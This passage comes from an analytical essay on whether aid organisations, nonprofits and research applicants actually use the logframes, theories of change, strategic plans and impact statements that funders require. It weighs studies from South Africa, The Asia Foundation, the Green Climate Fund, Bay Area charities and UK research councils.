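Between 1999 and 2003, researchers in the UK, South Africa and Uganda studied how donors' conditions affected NGOs. They followed what they call the aid chain, the route money takes from a donor through an international NGO to a local NGO and then to a community. In the UK, Tina Wallace and Jenny Chapman interviewed several funders and more than 15 NGOs. *Negotiating aid* (Bornstein, Hyman and colleagues, 2004), a draft report on South Africa, describes interviews and fieldwork with 17 South African NGOs. The researchers chose nine organisations for closer study that received British government money through five international NGOs. They held interviews and focus groups, read internal documents and visited projects. They tried to meet fieldworkers as well as directors. To see how the organisations were changing, they also examined all 409 development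 jobs advertised in a national newspaper in three selected years.

The researchers found clear evidence that management methods were spreading through the conditions attached to grants. They could not closely link these methods to better management or better results, though interviews and visits could hardly have isolated such a benefit. Many respondents found the requirements distracting, confusing or even destructive. These problems can't all be attributed to the logframe, because the conditions also covered strategic plans, business plans and monitoring systems.

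A few South African NGOs contested the requirements, and several of these insisted on new ways of operating. Many were willing to do what donors asked and very anxious to prove themselves effective. Others agreed to the terms and then didn't follow them, because they lacked the capacity or because the terms made no sense to them. Among NGOs that complied or pretended to, Bornstein and colleagues describe a gap between the work on the ground and how it was presented to funders, along with exaggerated claims and a preference for secrecy. They think this secrecy made it harder for organisations to learn. Meyer and Rowan had left open whether decoupling harms an organisation, and this is some evidence that it can. A few NGOs said donors' conditions had led them to improve.

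The team acknowledges that it began by suspecting these tools were peripheral to the real work of development. But in Bornstein's earlier South African research, which Bakewell and Garbutt quote, managers at all levels described the logframe much as its advocates do, as a good way to summarise a project and check that it made sense. They objected mainly to the style of management it encouraged, which they called sterile and soulless.

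Bakewell and Garbutt based much of their account of the buffer role on Bornstein's South African work, so their account is not a second, independent finding.

### How much the five tests can settle

The best evidence on when logframes were written concerns the aid agencies' own officials. MacArthur describes a 1986 review of the British aid ministry's first year with the logframe, which found that some officers had tacked it on to projects in the last stages of appraisal. Basil Cracknell, who carried out the review, later wrote that it would be better to discard the logframe than to use it only in this way. In 1994 another official, quoted by Gasper, still called it a desk exercise that people usually completed at the last minute to secure funding. Practice varies more among NGOs, since facilitators write the logframe as they plan and translators write it afterwards.

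The evidence on authorship is similarly mixed. Office staff, small groups of experts and hired consultants wrote some of the documents, and participants in large workshops wrote others.

Bakewell and Garbutt's method could hardly show whether staff consulted the logframe. A manager at headquarters knows whether she has looked at a logframe lately but can only guess what a field office does with its copy. Bornstein and colleagues got closer by visiting projects. They found that some NGOs ignored conditions they had accepted, but this general finding does not establish who read which document before making a decision.

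The sources agree most about revision. MacArthur cites an internal USAID review of 263 project evaluations from 1984, which found that in many cases the original assumptions no longer applied after a few years and nobody had changed them. The British ministry avoided this problem by preparing a new logframe when an evaluation showed that a project had to change, and its officials were quite happy to have several versions on file. Logframes could therefore be kept up to date. But a revision that follows a donor's evaluation does not pass the test, because the donor prompted it.

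There is least evidence on whether the documents affected the work. USAID's out-of-date assumptions show that the documents stayed the same, but staff may still have changed what they did. To find out, someone would have to identify projects in which a link had failed and track how staff responded. The unbuilt extension in Central America is one such case, but it is hard to classify because the partner eventually changed course despite its logframe and needed the NGO's permission to do so.

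Some organisations also appear to have used the logframe a great deal. Martinez (2014), in *Accounting for International Development Non-Governmental Organizations (NGOs)*, studied NGOs in Guatemala and El Salvador through interviews and observation of office and project work. He found that staff combined the logframe, originally a form for designing projects, with other management and accounting documents and came to use it to control strategy, operations and budgets. Those logframes had planning use because they affected what people did and how they spent money. But staff can keep to a budget derived from a logframe for years without asking whether the logframe's causal claims are true.

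## Did theories of change avoid the logframe's faults?

Advocates of theories of change hoped that the new format would make staff ask that question. Duncan Green of Oxfam saw the logframe as a good idea that the aid business had gradually reduced to box-ticking, and he worried that the same would happen to theories of change. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, describes how it could. A new approach starts out vague, which frees people to think broadly about their work. If it becomes popular, managers come under pressure to codify and standardise it, and may lose what was most valuable about it. Green didn't think this was inevitable, because organisations have some choice in how far they go along with donors.

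His evidence came from The Asia Foundation, a nonprofit development organisation based in San Francisco, which let London School of Economics researchers study how its country offices used theories of change.

### Inside The Asia Foundation

*Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014) brings together the results of this research, which began in 2012. It covered community mediation in Nepal and Sri Lanka, conflict management in the Philippines, and local government and community policing in Timor-Leste. The researchers generally spent about three months in each country and regularly discussed their work with the staff. Valters then interviewed staff in all four countries about the experience, interviewed DFID officials and attended workshops. He also spent six months as a research fellow with the Foundation in Sri Lanka.

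DFID paid for both the research and the main programmes under study, so the staff and the researchers shared a funder. Several staff still spoke bluntly about DFID. An organisation that invites academics to criticise its theories is probably more reflective than most, and the researchers' questions may have prompted some of the reflection they observed. Valters also reports what people said about their theories far more often than how those theories affected their decisions.

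The theories began as "if… then" statements. One from the Philippines was that if the Foundation supported communities' own efforts to improve relations with the security forces, violent incidents would become rarer and less severe. The assumption was that poor communication caused many of them. A few people, often senior country staff, usually wrote each theory, with little involvement from the governments, partners or residents concerned.

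### Four offices

Jaime Faustino, who directed an economic reform programme in the Philippines, told Valters that he might have three versions of his theory "in the same day, literally". He and his colleagues kept asking whether it still matched what was happening. The country director, Steven Rood, wanted the team and outsiders to criticise the theory regularly. Staff on one project said they had used a theory of change from the start instead of a logframe because the work needed flexibility.

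Faustino took up the approach because it was "the flavour of the month" with donors, but he called himself a convert because he found it useful. His account is evidence that a document written for a donor need not be a ritual.

However, much of the case for the Philippines office rests on Faustino. Four of the paper's most favourable remarks, which appear in different places and under different descriptions, come from a single interview with him. The DFID programme the researchers studied there dealt with conflict, not economic reform, and Valters also used that office to examine a partnership funded by the Australian government. Faustino's habits may therefore reveal little about how the conflict team worked.

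The Timor-Leste office took almost the opposite approach to its theory. Rowland and Smith spent about eight weeks there in 2013 researching *Rebuilding State-Society Relations in Post-War States* (2014). The office was helping village chiefs form associations to press the government for better services. Village councils had no formal place in the state, and nobody knew whether the government would keep its promise to decentralise. An adviser to the team, whom Valters describes as an academic, wrote a deliberately "abstract" and "nebulous" theory so that the team could change its methods if evidence showed they weren't working.

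The theory was written only in English, not in Tetun, the local language, and some staff struggled with the wording. But Rowland and Smith found that everyone on the team could talk fluently about its main ideas, which the managers had explained to them. They conclude that the staff's gaps in knowledge were only in the details. However, most of the team had also worked on an earlier programme, which USAID funded from 2008 to 2012. During that programme, village chiefs and district officials had asked for some kind of association. The staff may have learned the ideas from that experience rather than from the theory.

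The office's research is better evidence that the theory of change was used for planning. The team carried out three studies of the programme and its effect on relations between citizens and the state, and used the findings to design the next phases. The programme manager said that doing research alongside a running programme had been unusual, and that the theory of change approach had made it possible.

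The Timorese theory was abstract enough to leave staff free to change their methods, but it gave them little help in recognising when they should, and some said they needed more guidance on how to evaluate the programme. A very broad theory is hard to contradict. If the donor in the invented police district believes that better relations between officers and residents will eventually make the district more peaceful, disappointing figures in the third year would not refute this, since the change may still be on its way. The claim that officers hold back for lack of skill is easier to test, because a few interviews could show that it is false.

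In Sri Lanka, the Foundation had supported the Ministry of Justice's mediation boards for more than twenty years. The principles of the work had stayed the same, but the Foundation had given donors a wider range of reasons for it over time. In early documents it often cited access to justice. It later added social harmony and better relations between the state and its citizens, for which Valters found little evidence. State-society relations were a DFID priority, and the Foundation used them to justify all its programmes under the DFID agreement. A programme officer in Colombo admitted that the claim was an assumption, because staff did not know how far people associated the boards with the government.

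The ministry responsible for the boards did not help develop the wider claims. Two senior staff in Colombo told Valters that the process would be "much more solid" without the donor, because they would no longer have to put "round pegs in square holes".

The rationale for mediation in Nepal also widened, but not just to please donors. Danielle Stein found that the change came at least partly from project-site reports of benefits nobody had foreseen. Staff were learning from the field, although what they learned made the claims more ambitious. In *Community Mediation and Social Harmony in Nepal* (2013), Stein then tested the claim about social harmony in six districts. According to a companion paper, she found evidence of more harmony for individuals but not for whole communities.

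By then, programme staff and even local mediators were routinely repeating claims that lacked strong evidence. A theory of change can evidently affect how people describe their work without affecting the work. Sagar Prasai, the deputy head of the Nepal office, said donors used the theory to see whether a programme was justifiable, and he knew of no particular tool for checking later whether the theory was right. In the same interview, though, he praised the format for giving weight to assumptions, which he said a logframe treats "as if they don't matter".

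The Asia Foundation later stated its claims more carefully. *Building Justice and Peace from Below* (2016) discusses how its mediation programmes in the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Nepal "may (or may not)" contribute to access to justice and better social relations. Although the claims changed, the mediation may have continued as before.

### What separated the offices

The five tests give different results for the four offices, though the evidence for some of them is thin.

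| Test | Philippines | Timor-Leste | Sri Lanka | Nepal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Passes for at least one project | Fails: the plan for associations came first | Fails: the work was two decades old | Probably fails: some claims followed field reports |
| Authorship | Probably passes | Mixed: an adviser wrote it, drawing on managers' experience | Mixed: the ministry had no part | Unclear |
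| Consultation | Probably passes | Staff used the ideas more than the text | Mainly to describe the work to donors | Mainly to describe the goals |
| Revision | Passes, on one director's word | Unclear: the author wanted constant revisiting | Probably for DFID | Probably for DFID |
| Consequence | No case reported | Research shaped later phases, but no failed link reported | No case reported | No case reported |

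The entries on revision for Sri Lanka and Nepal are partly inferred. Valters writes that offices outside the Philippines reopened their theories largely because they had to submit them to DFID, but he doesn't name those offices. To explain the pattern, he quotes Prasai, from Nepal.

The bottom row is the most important but contains the least information. Tom Parks, a former regional director at the Foundation, told a public conference that the process was "a great way of discrediting bad theories" and that he had seen this happen. If he is right, this is the study's best evidence that the documents affected the work. But Valters does not report which theories the staff discarded or what they did differently afterwards.

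Silas Everett, who had run the Timor-Leste office before moving to Cambodia, gave the more specific example of a group of young people who asked the Foundation to fund an online campaign about illegal logging. Everett said that he would have had concerns anyway, but that his experience with theories of change led him to ask deeper questions. Because the Foundation was the funder, this is a case of using theories of change to select projects. He did not say whether the group got the money.

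Flexible funding can't by itself explain why the offices differed, because the main programmes in all four countries came under the same five-year agreement. Staff in Timor-Leste valued DFID's terms, which let them add activities as the programme developed, such as a small fund for events that the village associations proposed.

Offices also differed in who would read their theories. The Philippines office did not have to publish its theories, and Faustino said this was why the exercise worked so well. Elsewhere, staff had to consider what governments and partners might think. Parks said some drivers of change in the countries where the Foundation worked were things "we simply can't write down". Valters gives the example of police reform after a war, where vague language may be the only way to get a programme past donors, their publics and the host government. A team that has agreed on such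 language still needs a franker account to plan with, but may not write it down.

The age of the programme probably mattered too. Faustino's colleagues could use a theory to decide how to set up a project, while the staff in Colombo were describing boards that a ministry had run for decades. By then, even an honest theory could affect few decisions.

In *Six Key Findings on the Use of Theories of Change*, Valters (2014) puts more weight on individuals. He writes that "personalities matter" because they determine whether an office treats the theory as a way to learn or a way to get money. This is plausible but hard to use as an explanation, since the main sign that someone had the right personality is that they used the theory. With only four offices that differed in several ways, nobody can tell which difference was decisive.

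Theories of change improved on the logframe in one respect, by requiring staff to argue for each step. Staff who disliked the logframe's assumptions column welcomed this, and one employee in Timor-Leste said the exercise made them "revisit the 'why'" of their work. But theories of change did not fix the logframe's other faults, because these came mostly from the relationship with the donor. Staff still wrote theories for work they had already chosen. They also hesitated to revise them, partly because a change might cause trouble with donors and possibly cost money, and partly because the theory played little part in their daily work.

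Logframes also remained in use. At a workshop in 2014, some of the Foundation's staff suggested using a logframe where the route to a result was clear and a theory of change where they expected to adapt. Valters doubted that they would have the choice, because donors were more likely to require a logframe and treat the theory of change as an extra. The two documents would then have to agree, so a team could not freely revise its theory while the donor held the team to the logframe. One DFID adviser told Valters that theories of change had become "another corporate stick to beat people with".

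### Better documents at the Green Climate Fund

Later in 2014, in a post on The Asia Foundation's blog, *Can Theories of Change Help Us ‘Do Development Differently?’*, Valters warned that people "get better at bluffing". He could imagine every proposal coming with a lengthy theory of change while donors kept funding the same programmes. If he was right, the documents could improve for years without any change in the work.

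Theory-of-change documents have improved at one large funder, the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries that cut emissions or help people adapt to climate change. In *The Fourth Evaluability Assessment of the Green Climate Fund's Funding Proposals*, Baek, Barone and colleagues (2026) assessed all 286 proposals in the fund's approved portfolio at the end of 2024. Most of the team worked for the fund's own evaluation unit. For each question, the team rated a proposal as low, medium or high risk. On the theory of change, low risk meant that the proposal set it out well, and high risk meant that it had none, relied on unverified assumptions or left out critical details.

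| Share of proposals with the best rating | Approved 2015–2019 (121) | Approved 2020–2023 (121) | Approved 2024 (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the theory of change | 38% | 38% | 89% |
| Clear causal pathways | 36% | 47% | 70% |
| Good evidence cited for the links | 50% | 51% | 57% |
| Methods for measuring the project's effects | 15% | 13% | 52% |
| Unintended consequences identified | 38% | 11% | 0% |

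The ratings in the first and last rows moved in opposite directions. By 2024 nearly nine in ten approved proposals had a well-argued theory of change, but none dealt well with unintended consequences, though four in five discussed them incompletely. Applicants getting better at making a case for their projects could explain this pattern, since a frank account of possible harm makes a proposal less persuasive, but the ratings cannot establish that motive. Baek and colleagues attribute the general improvement to the fund and its partners learning from feedback and experience.

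The new application form that the fund introduced in 2022 seems to explain little of the rise. The share of proposals with a well-argued theory was 36 percent before the change and 64 percent after it, but most of that increase came in 2024. Of the 95 proposals approved on the new form, 44 date from 2024 and 51 from 2022 and 2023. The published percentages imply that about 22 of those 51, or 43 percent, had a well-argued theory, only slightly more than under the old form. Baek and colleagues are also reluctant to credit the form with the improvement in their ratings, because risks had been falling gradually for years.

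These figures cover only proposals the fund approved, so they can't show whether a good theory of change helps an applicant win funding. They also can't show whether projects used their theories for planning, because the raters worked only from the proposals. The Green Climate Fund Independent Evaluation Unit's *IEU examines what makes GCF projects ready for evaluation* states that such reviews do not assess how projects perform.

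Two teams could submit identical theories for the police programme, and a rater would have to score them the same even if only one team ever used its theory.

A team that plans well can also have a weak document. A rater would probably have marked the Timorese theory down for vagueness, yet the team behind it did research and used the results. An audit of documents would have missed this, along with Faustino's second and third versions of the day.

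Good citations also do not show that evidence influenced the plan. Cieslik and Leeuwis, in *Theorising Theories of Change in International Development*, argue that the evidence in theories of change rarely goes beyond evaluations of similar projects. An applicant can look for these after choosing the project. An Asia Foundation staff member suggested treating evidence in aid as courts do, with rules about what is admissible. Valters objected that a lawyer builds a case from the facts that fit and discards the others, which is a dangerous way to design a programme.

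After approval, a team can respond to a failed link in its theory only if it finds out about the failure. In the audit, 89 percent of proposals from 2024 had a well-argued theory but only 52 percent had a well-described method for measuring the project's effects, so at least 37 percent had the first without the second. Some of those teams may work out a method once the project is running, since proposals often change during implementation. Those that don't could follow a mistaken theory to the end of the grant without noticing.

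In 2026 the fund's evaluation unit planned to start rating its partners' midterm and final project evaluations. Those evaluations could show whether a theory of change guided the work, if the evaluators record what staff did when a step in the theory failed.

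## How common is ceremonial planning among nonprofits?

Researchers studied the aid organisations described so far because those organisations answered a questionnaire, employed the researcher or invited academics in. These cases can show how a document becomes a ritual, but not how often it happens. To estimate that, researchers have to choose organisations at random and ask them all the same questions.

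In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) studied ceremonial planning among charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They asked about strategic plans, not theories of change. A strategic plan is a formal document that sets an organisation's goals for a fixed period and describes how it will use its resources to reach them. Unlike a theory of change, it need not explain why the activities should produce the results. But funders often ask for strategic plans too, and an organisation can just as easily write one and forget it.

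### Plans that nobody could find

The researchers drew their sample from 7,106 charities that had filed tax returns in 2000. They approached 264 and interviewed the leaders of 200, usually in the charity's offices. About half the charities had annual budgets below $200,000. The researchers asked each leader whether the charity had a strategy or planning document and, if so, what had prompted it, who took part and how it helped.

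Ninety-three leaders said they had a plan or were writing their first. The researchers could not classify the answers of 13, who knew too little about the plan or would say too little. Twenty-four of the other 80 (30 percent) had a plan that did not affect daily operations. Bromley and colleagues call this symbolic adoption. Some of these directors described the plan as a doorstop, couldn't find it or couldn't remember what was in it. The director of a youth centre said planning was helpful "because it's what other people want".

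Not all 24 had written their plans for show. The leader of an infertility support group recalled long discussions that led to what felt like real decisions, until the group realised it couldn't afford to hire anyone. Bromley and colleagues stress that organisations may fail to carry out a plan for lack of money or foresight. The infertility group meant to follow its plan, so the plan probably doesn't count as a ritual document.

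Another 49 leaders (61 percent) described planning as a routine that had changed how people worked. One said it never stopped, "like painting the Golden Gate Bridge". Bromley and colleagues call this symbolic implementation because the leaders couldn't tell whether planning brought them closer to their mission. Their extreme example is an imagined school that spends so much time and money on planning that it has to close. These 49 plans were used for planning, so it would be wrong to add them to the previous group and conclude that nine in ten plans were rituals.

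The answers came almost entirely from the people in charge, who may believe that a plan guides the work when their staff have never read it. The answers were also hard to classify. Two of the researchers checked their coding on a subsample and agreed on how organisations used their plans only 74 percent of the time.

Each interview also captured a single moment, and eight organisations were moving between the two groups. The youth centre had written its plan a few years earlier because a public commission required one for a grant. The plan then took up a lot of the centre's time and affected its daily work. By the interview, the director was updating it alone about once a year and changing little. Bromley and colleagues saw no organisation move the other way, from ignoring a plan to using it.

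### Why some plans had no effect

Directors gave three kinds of reason for planning, and many gave more than one. Of the 80 directors, 71 mentioned opportunistic reasons, which concerned an immediate need, usually money. A dance company applied for a federal arts grant to see what would happen, won it, and had to write its first plan. Another director recalled that a Hewlett Foundation official who believed in planning had said the organisation needed a plan: "So we did it, of course."

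Twenty-three directors gave associational reasons, which concerned the organisation's mission or identity. The director of a soup kitchen used planning to ask whether the community still needed the kitchen. Only 12 gave managerial reasons, meaning they saw planning as an ordinary part of running an organisation. One, who ran a music programme for young people, thought each employee's work plan should follow from the strategic plan.

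| | Plan had no effect on daily work (24) | Planning became routine (49) |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic reason | 21 (88%) | 44 (90%) |
| Associational reason | 8 (33%) | 12 (24%) |
| Managerial reason | 1 (4%) | 11 (22%) |
| People besides the director and board took part | 16 (67%) | 44 (90%) |
| Organisation planned at regular intervals | 9 (38%) | 34 (69%) |
| Director had two years or less in the job | 12 (50%) | 15 (31%) |

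Opportunistic reasons were about equally common in both groups, which is evidence against the assumption that a plan written for a funder will be ceremonial. Many organisations that planned for money went on to use the plan, much as Faustino in the Philippines came to value a format he had adopted because donors liked it. This doesn't prove that funders' demands are harmless, because the opportunistic category includes needs unrelated to funders, such as a personnel policy, and too few directors lacked an opportunistic reason to make a useful comparison.

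Participation separated the groups better. Of the 13 plans that involved only directors and boards, 8 had no effect on daily work, compared with 16 of the 60 that involved other people. This suggests that who writes a plan may reveal more about whether it is used than one would expect, given how easy it is to hire a good writer. But involving one extra group was enough to count as participation, and those who took part may have had little influence. *How Consultants Shape Nonprofits* describes how power relations among consultants, funders, clients and communities affect whose ideas get priority in a strategic plan.

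Organisations that gave managerial reasons for planning were also more likely to report using their plans, but this finding is partly circular. A director who considers planning a normal part of the job is likely to say that the organisation uses its plan.

The groups were too small for the usual statistical methods, so Bromley and colleagues looked for combinations of characteristics that tended to accompany each outcome. One combination, a new director who left staff out of the planning, accounted for 21 percent of the plans that had no effect, or only about five organisations. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 possible combinations, far more than the 80 organisations, and the researchers say that the patterns do not establish causes.

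Hwang and Bromley, in *Internal and External Determinants of Formal Plans in the Nonprofit Sector*, used interviews with 200 Bay Area leaders to study which nonprofits have a formal plan. Size and capacity mattered, but both had less effect when nonprofits had links to an outside world that expects formal management. They conclude that practical need does not fully explain why nonprofits plan. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument about legitimacy, but the study covers only whether organisations adopt plans, not whether they use them.

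### Counting logic models

Surveys by Innovation Network, a nonprofit evaluation and consulting firm, cover theories of change more directly, though they group them with logic models. In *State of Evaluation 2012* (2012), 535 American nonprofits said whether they had evaluated their work, and 359 of them had done so and rated their own evaluation capacity as medium or high. Of those 359, 209 (58 percent) had a logic model or similar document, and 149 of the 209 (71 percent) had updated it within the past year. The corresponding shares in *State of Evaluation 2016* (2016) were 62 and 74 percent.

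More than seven in ten of these documents appear to pass the revision test, but the published figures don't show what changed or whether a funder prompted the update. The youth centre's director, for example, could truthfully have reported updating a plan every year even though it had stopped affecting the centre's work.

In the 2012 survey, 76 percent of the 234 organisations that reported when they developed their logic models said they did so before the programme or strategy began. Taken at face value, this is much better practice than that of the British officials who added logframes in the last stages of appraisal, though some of the organisations may still have chosen their activities before developing the model.

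Executives completed 84 percent of the questionnaires in 2012, and people tend to describe their own organisations generously. All 450 organisations that answered a question about their evaluation findings said they used them. In 2016, 91 percent said they used evaluation results to plan or revise programmes, yet only 69 percent disagreed that most of the data they collected went unused. An organisation that uses a small part of its data could truthfully give both answers, but they suggest that respondents may report "using" something even when they use it very little.

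Low response is a further problem. In 2016 Innovation Network emailed 37,440 organisations and received 1,125 replies, a response rate of 3 percent. The rate was 8.35 percent among people who received and opened the invitation and had not opted out of such surveys. Organisations interested in evaluation were probably more likely to reply, and respondents in both surveys were larger than average.

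Even a modest bias of this kind could distort the results. In 2016, 58 percent of all respondents, including those with little evaluation capacity, had a logic model or theory of change. If organisations with such a document were twice as likely to reply as those without one, a true share of 41 percent would have appeared in the survey as 58 percent.

Small changes between surveys mean little. Among large organisations, the share that had created or revised a logic model or theory of change in the previous year fell from 56 percent in 2010 to 45 percent in 2012. Bridgespan's *Social Sector Measurement* (2013), a commentary from a nonprofit consultancy, called it regrettable that fewer nonprofits were revising their documents. By 2016 the share among large organisations had returned to 56 percent.

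The 2016 respondents described their work in 2015, so these figures are more than ten years old. *Breaking Good?* (Meyer, 2025) reviews three decades of research on managerial practices in nonprofits but does not update the count. Early scholars warned that such practices would cause mission drift and bureaucracy, and later scholars distinguished more carefully between practices.

### Do foundations use these models themselves?

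In 2011, the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which studies foundations, asked the chief executives of American foundations that gave at least $5 million a year whether they used logic models or theories of change in their own work. Brock (2012) reports in *Data Point* that 29 percent said they used one to guide all of their work, 40 percent some of it and 31 percent none.

Among the chief executives who used these models, 80 percent gave a high priority to assessing their foundation's effectiveness, compared with about 60 percent of the others. The models may have encouraged this interest, or executives who already had it may have been more likely to adopt them. Brock does not report how many of the foundations that avoided the models still asked grantees for them, so we can't tell from her figures whether foundations demanded models they wouldn't use themselves. Bridgespan cites another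 of the center's studies on a related question, in which only 32 percent of nonprofits said their foundation funders had helped them measure progress.

Brock describes two opposing views of these models. Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, and his former colleague Hal Harvey argued that a plausible theory of change is better than none, even if untested, and that testing makes it a sounder basis for strategy. William Schambra of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, thought funders shouldn't try to solve a problem in advance "with a bunch of flow charts and variables", because events won't follow the chart.

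Schambra's objection is in one way the opposite of the complaint about rituals, because he worries about funders who believe their theories and act on them. If he is right, a foundation may do less harm by leaving its theory unused than by following it. He would expect cases like the Central American partner that felt bound to put up a building for a failing business.

Defenders can reply that a theory should change as the facts come in. This works best when mistakes show up early, before much money is spent, as they could in the police district's hospital records. A foundation that hopes to change a country's politics over twenty years may not learn that its theory is wrong until it has spent most of the money, so Schambra's advice looks stronger in that case.

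### What nonprofits say in public

What a nonprofit publishes can overstate or understate its management practices, which can mislead an outsider who can't interview the director. *Decoupling Under Scrutiny* (Brandtner, 2021) compared survey answers about management practices from nonprofits in a large American metropolitan area with five million words of text from their websites, and found that the two were often inconsistent. Organisations with professional staff and those that evaluated their work were less likely to embellish, but many nonprofits still made a show of businesslike management, particularly if their missions were tangible.

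Ratings, by contrast, led nonprofits to play down management practices they used. *Managing the Magic*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of Brandtner's study, compares the survey answers and websites of 175 Bay Area nonprofits. It attributes the understatement to nonprofits' mixed audiences, some of whom want charities to be methodical while others value them for their ideals. A charity might therefore use a careful theory of change every week but fill its website with stories about the people it helps.

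A nonprofit that uses a plan but hides it also has a gap between talk and practice, which is a form of decoupling. Counting all such gaps would therefore overstate the number of nonprofits whose planning is only ceremonial.

Horvath argues in *Organizational supererogation and the transformation of nonprofit accountability* that nonprofits responded to outside scrutiny by doing more than it required. He followed 200 randomly chosen Bay Area nonprofits from 2002 to 2016, using interviews, surveys, websites and 2,391 tax returns. He also interviewed six accountants who worked with nonprofits.

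Directors had many complaints about the evaluations that funders and others imposed on them. In 2005, 74 percent of organisations that had to report to outsiders saw a major difference between their own idea of success and the outsiders' idea. "We gotta let them play some basketball," said the director of an after-school club where staff had to teach basketball players to take their own pulses and then record the results for nine weeks.

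Many such organisations published much more than anyone required, although Meyer and Rowan's theory would lead you to expect them to file the minimum and carry on as before. The median length of the tax return section describing a nonprofit's accomplishments rose from 5 lines in 2002 to 12 in 2015. One organisation attached transcripts of all its meetings, and its accountant advised it to disclose less. Some reported disappointing results. One group that placed clients with local employers disclosed that only 9 of its 24 business partners had hired anyone from its programmes.

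Horvath's explanation is that nonprofits disliked the particular measures but believed in accountability, so they devised their own measures to suit their work. By 2016, 52 percent had hired researchers to evaluate their programmes or added evaluation to an employee's job. The head of a group that ran software workshops said feedback helped it discontinue programmes that did not meet the community's needs. Closing a programme because of feedback would pass the test of consequence, although Horvath doesn't identify a programme that the group closed.

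Brandtner and Horvath measured different things, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Brandtner looked at whether public statements matched reported practice, and Horvath mainly at whether organisations disclosed more than they had to. An organisation can publish twelve lines when five would be enough and still give a misleading picture of how it is run. Some of the longer statements also read like advertisements. In its 42-line statement for 2015, the after-school club said it was "thrilled" about a student's competition wins. Horvath found no statistically significant evidence that concern for reputation explained the growth in disclosure, but this does not rule it out.

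Horvath's evidence weighs against the idea that an imposed requirement usually leads to empty compliance. Some of the nonprofits seem to have started evaluating their work seriously because they resented how others evaluated it. *San Francisco Bay Area*, which covers two decades of data on local nonprofits, also describes varied responses to outside pressure.

However, these studies are not independent. Horvath describes his paper as part of a larger project with Brandtner, Hwang, Powell and others, so much of the evidence probably comes from the same few hundred organisations. Those organisations work in one region, where several large foundations were early enthusiasts for measuring outcomes.

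### Between a quarter and a half

Only the study of strategic plans provides a rough estimate of how common ceremonial planning is. Of the 93 organisations with a plan, leaders of 24 (26 percent) said it did not affect daily work, while leaders of another 49 said planning had become routine. If all the plans outside that group of 49 were ceremonial, the total would be 44, or 47 percent. That total includes the plans of 13 directors who couldn't or wouldn't discuss them in detail. A director's inability to describe the plan is some reason to suspect that nobody used it, though several of the 13 may have been new or guarded.

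Neither figure is a firm limit. The lower one includes organisations that meant to follow their plans but ran out of money. The upper one relies on directors' accounts of their own planning, and some of the 49 plans may never have left the director's office. The sample is also small, so even if all 80 classifications were correct, a finding of 30 percent would be consistent with a true share of about 20 to 40 percent.

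The same counts are only 12 to 22 percent of all 200 charities, because more than half had no strategic plan. A funder that requires a plan from everyone would include organisations that had so far chosen not to write one, and they may behave differently from those that already had plans.

In Innovation Network's surveys, 29 percent of the documents in 2012 and 26 percent in 2016 had gone a year without an update. The similarity to the 30 percent in the Bay Area is a coincidence and doesn't confirm that figure, because a nonprofit can use an old document or update one only as a ritual.

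Theories of change could be ceremonial more or less often than strategic plans are. A strategic plan often comes with a budget, which constrains staff whether or not they like the plan. A theory of change usually doesn't, so it is probably easier to ignore. But a theory of change, like a logframe, can be useful mainly while a team is writing it, so a director might later describe the document as unused even though writing it helped the team.

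## What do researchers write when a funder asks for their path to impact?

Researchers may wait many years to learn whether their work has had any effect outside the university, while a soup kitchen can find out within weeks whether people still come for meals. Research results are uncertain and other people decide whether to use them, so a researcher can easily write a causal story that nobody can check before the grant ends. Funders of AI safety face this problem too, because their grants often pay for research.

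Suppose the donor in the invented police district pays a university team to study why quarrels turn violent. Injuries will fall only if the study gets a clear result, other researchers confirm it, somebody turns it into a method officers can use, and police forces adopt the method. If each step has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has succeeded, all four will succeed one time in 16. An honest team that stated those odds would fail 15 times in 16, while a team that exaggerated, and whose real chance was one in 160, would fail 159 times in 160. If the donor at first thinks the two kinds of team equally likely, seeing the project fail should raise the probability of exaggeration only from 50 to about 51 percent.

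Reviewers have even less information, because they read the application before the work starts. Social Science Space's *Think of impact statements as maps not short stories* (2020) describes their assessments of impact at that stage as judgements based on guesses.

### Two pages on who would benefit

For more than a decade, Britain's research councils, the public bodies that award research grants, asked applicants to describe their path to impact. Chubb (2017), in *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility*, traces the policy to the Warry report of 2006, which recommended that the councils assess proposals partly on their potential for impact. The councils introduced "impact plans" in 2007. Critics objected that academics could not predict the impact of their research, and in 2009 the councils replaced the plans with a document called Pathways to Impact.

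Applicants had two pages in the Pathways to Impact statement to explain how they would engage with people outside universities who might use the research, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. They also wrote an Impact Summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how. They could ask for money to carry out the plans. Applicants who saw no route to impact could explain why, and under the councils' policy this should not count against them.

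The new document was supposed to be a plan rather than a forecast. For example, the team studying quarrels could plan to present its findings to station commanders in the second year, and the donor could easily check whether that meeting took place. If the team forecast fewer injuries instead, nobody could check that for years.

RCUK, the councils' joint body, reviewed the policy and made it stricter (RCUK, 2015). For review panels meeting after 1 April 2015, a "clearly thought through and acceptable" statement became a condition of funding. Excellent research remained the main criterion, but reviewers also considered whether the applicant had chosen suitable beneficiaries and ways to reach them. Chubb writes that the statement could be the deciding factor between proposals. The councils therefore intended the statement for both planning and selection.

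*Pathways to excellence in public engagement* (Holliman, 2018) summarises a review that Holliman chaired for the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds fields such as astronomy and particle physics. Researchers were unsure whether they needed a good impact plan to get a grant, and it was unclear what counted as acceptable. Panels gave priority to what they considered genuine research activities, so applicants learned not to request money for impact. The review found little evidence that anyone actively managed the plans after the award.

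Researchers can easily drop a plan that has no funding. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* gives a slightly better picture from the university's mathematical, physical and life sciences departments, where about 15 percent of researchers used Pathways to request funding for public engagement. The others may have planned cheaper activities or other kinds of impact. But the same post says researchers often left the statement until the end and believed it played no real part in funding decisions.

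### Why the funder dropped it

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which had taken over the councils, decided in December 2019 to end the requirement from 1 March 2020. UKRI's *Pathways to Impact* (2020) credits the statement with "driving a culture change" and explains that a separate section was no longer needed because impact had become a core consideration throughout the application. UKRI also wanted to reduce bureaucracy.

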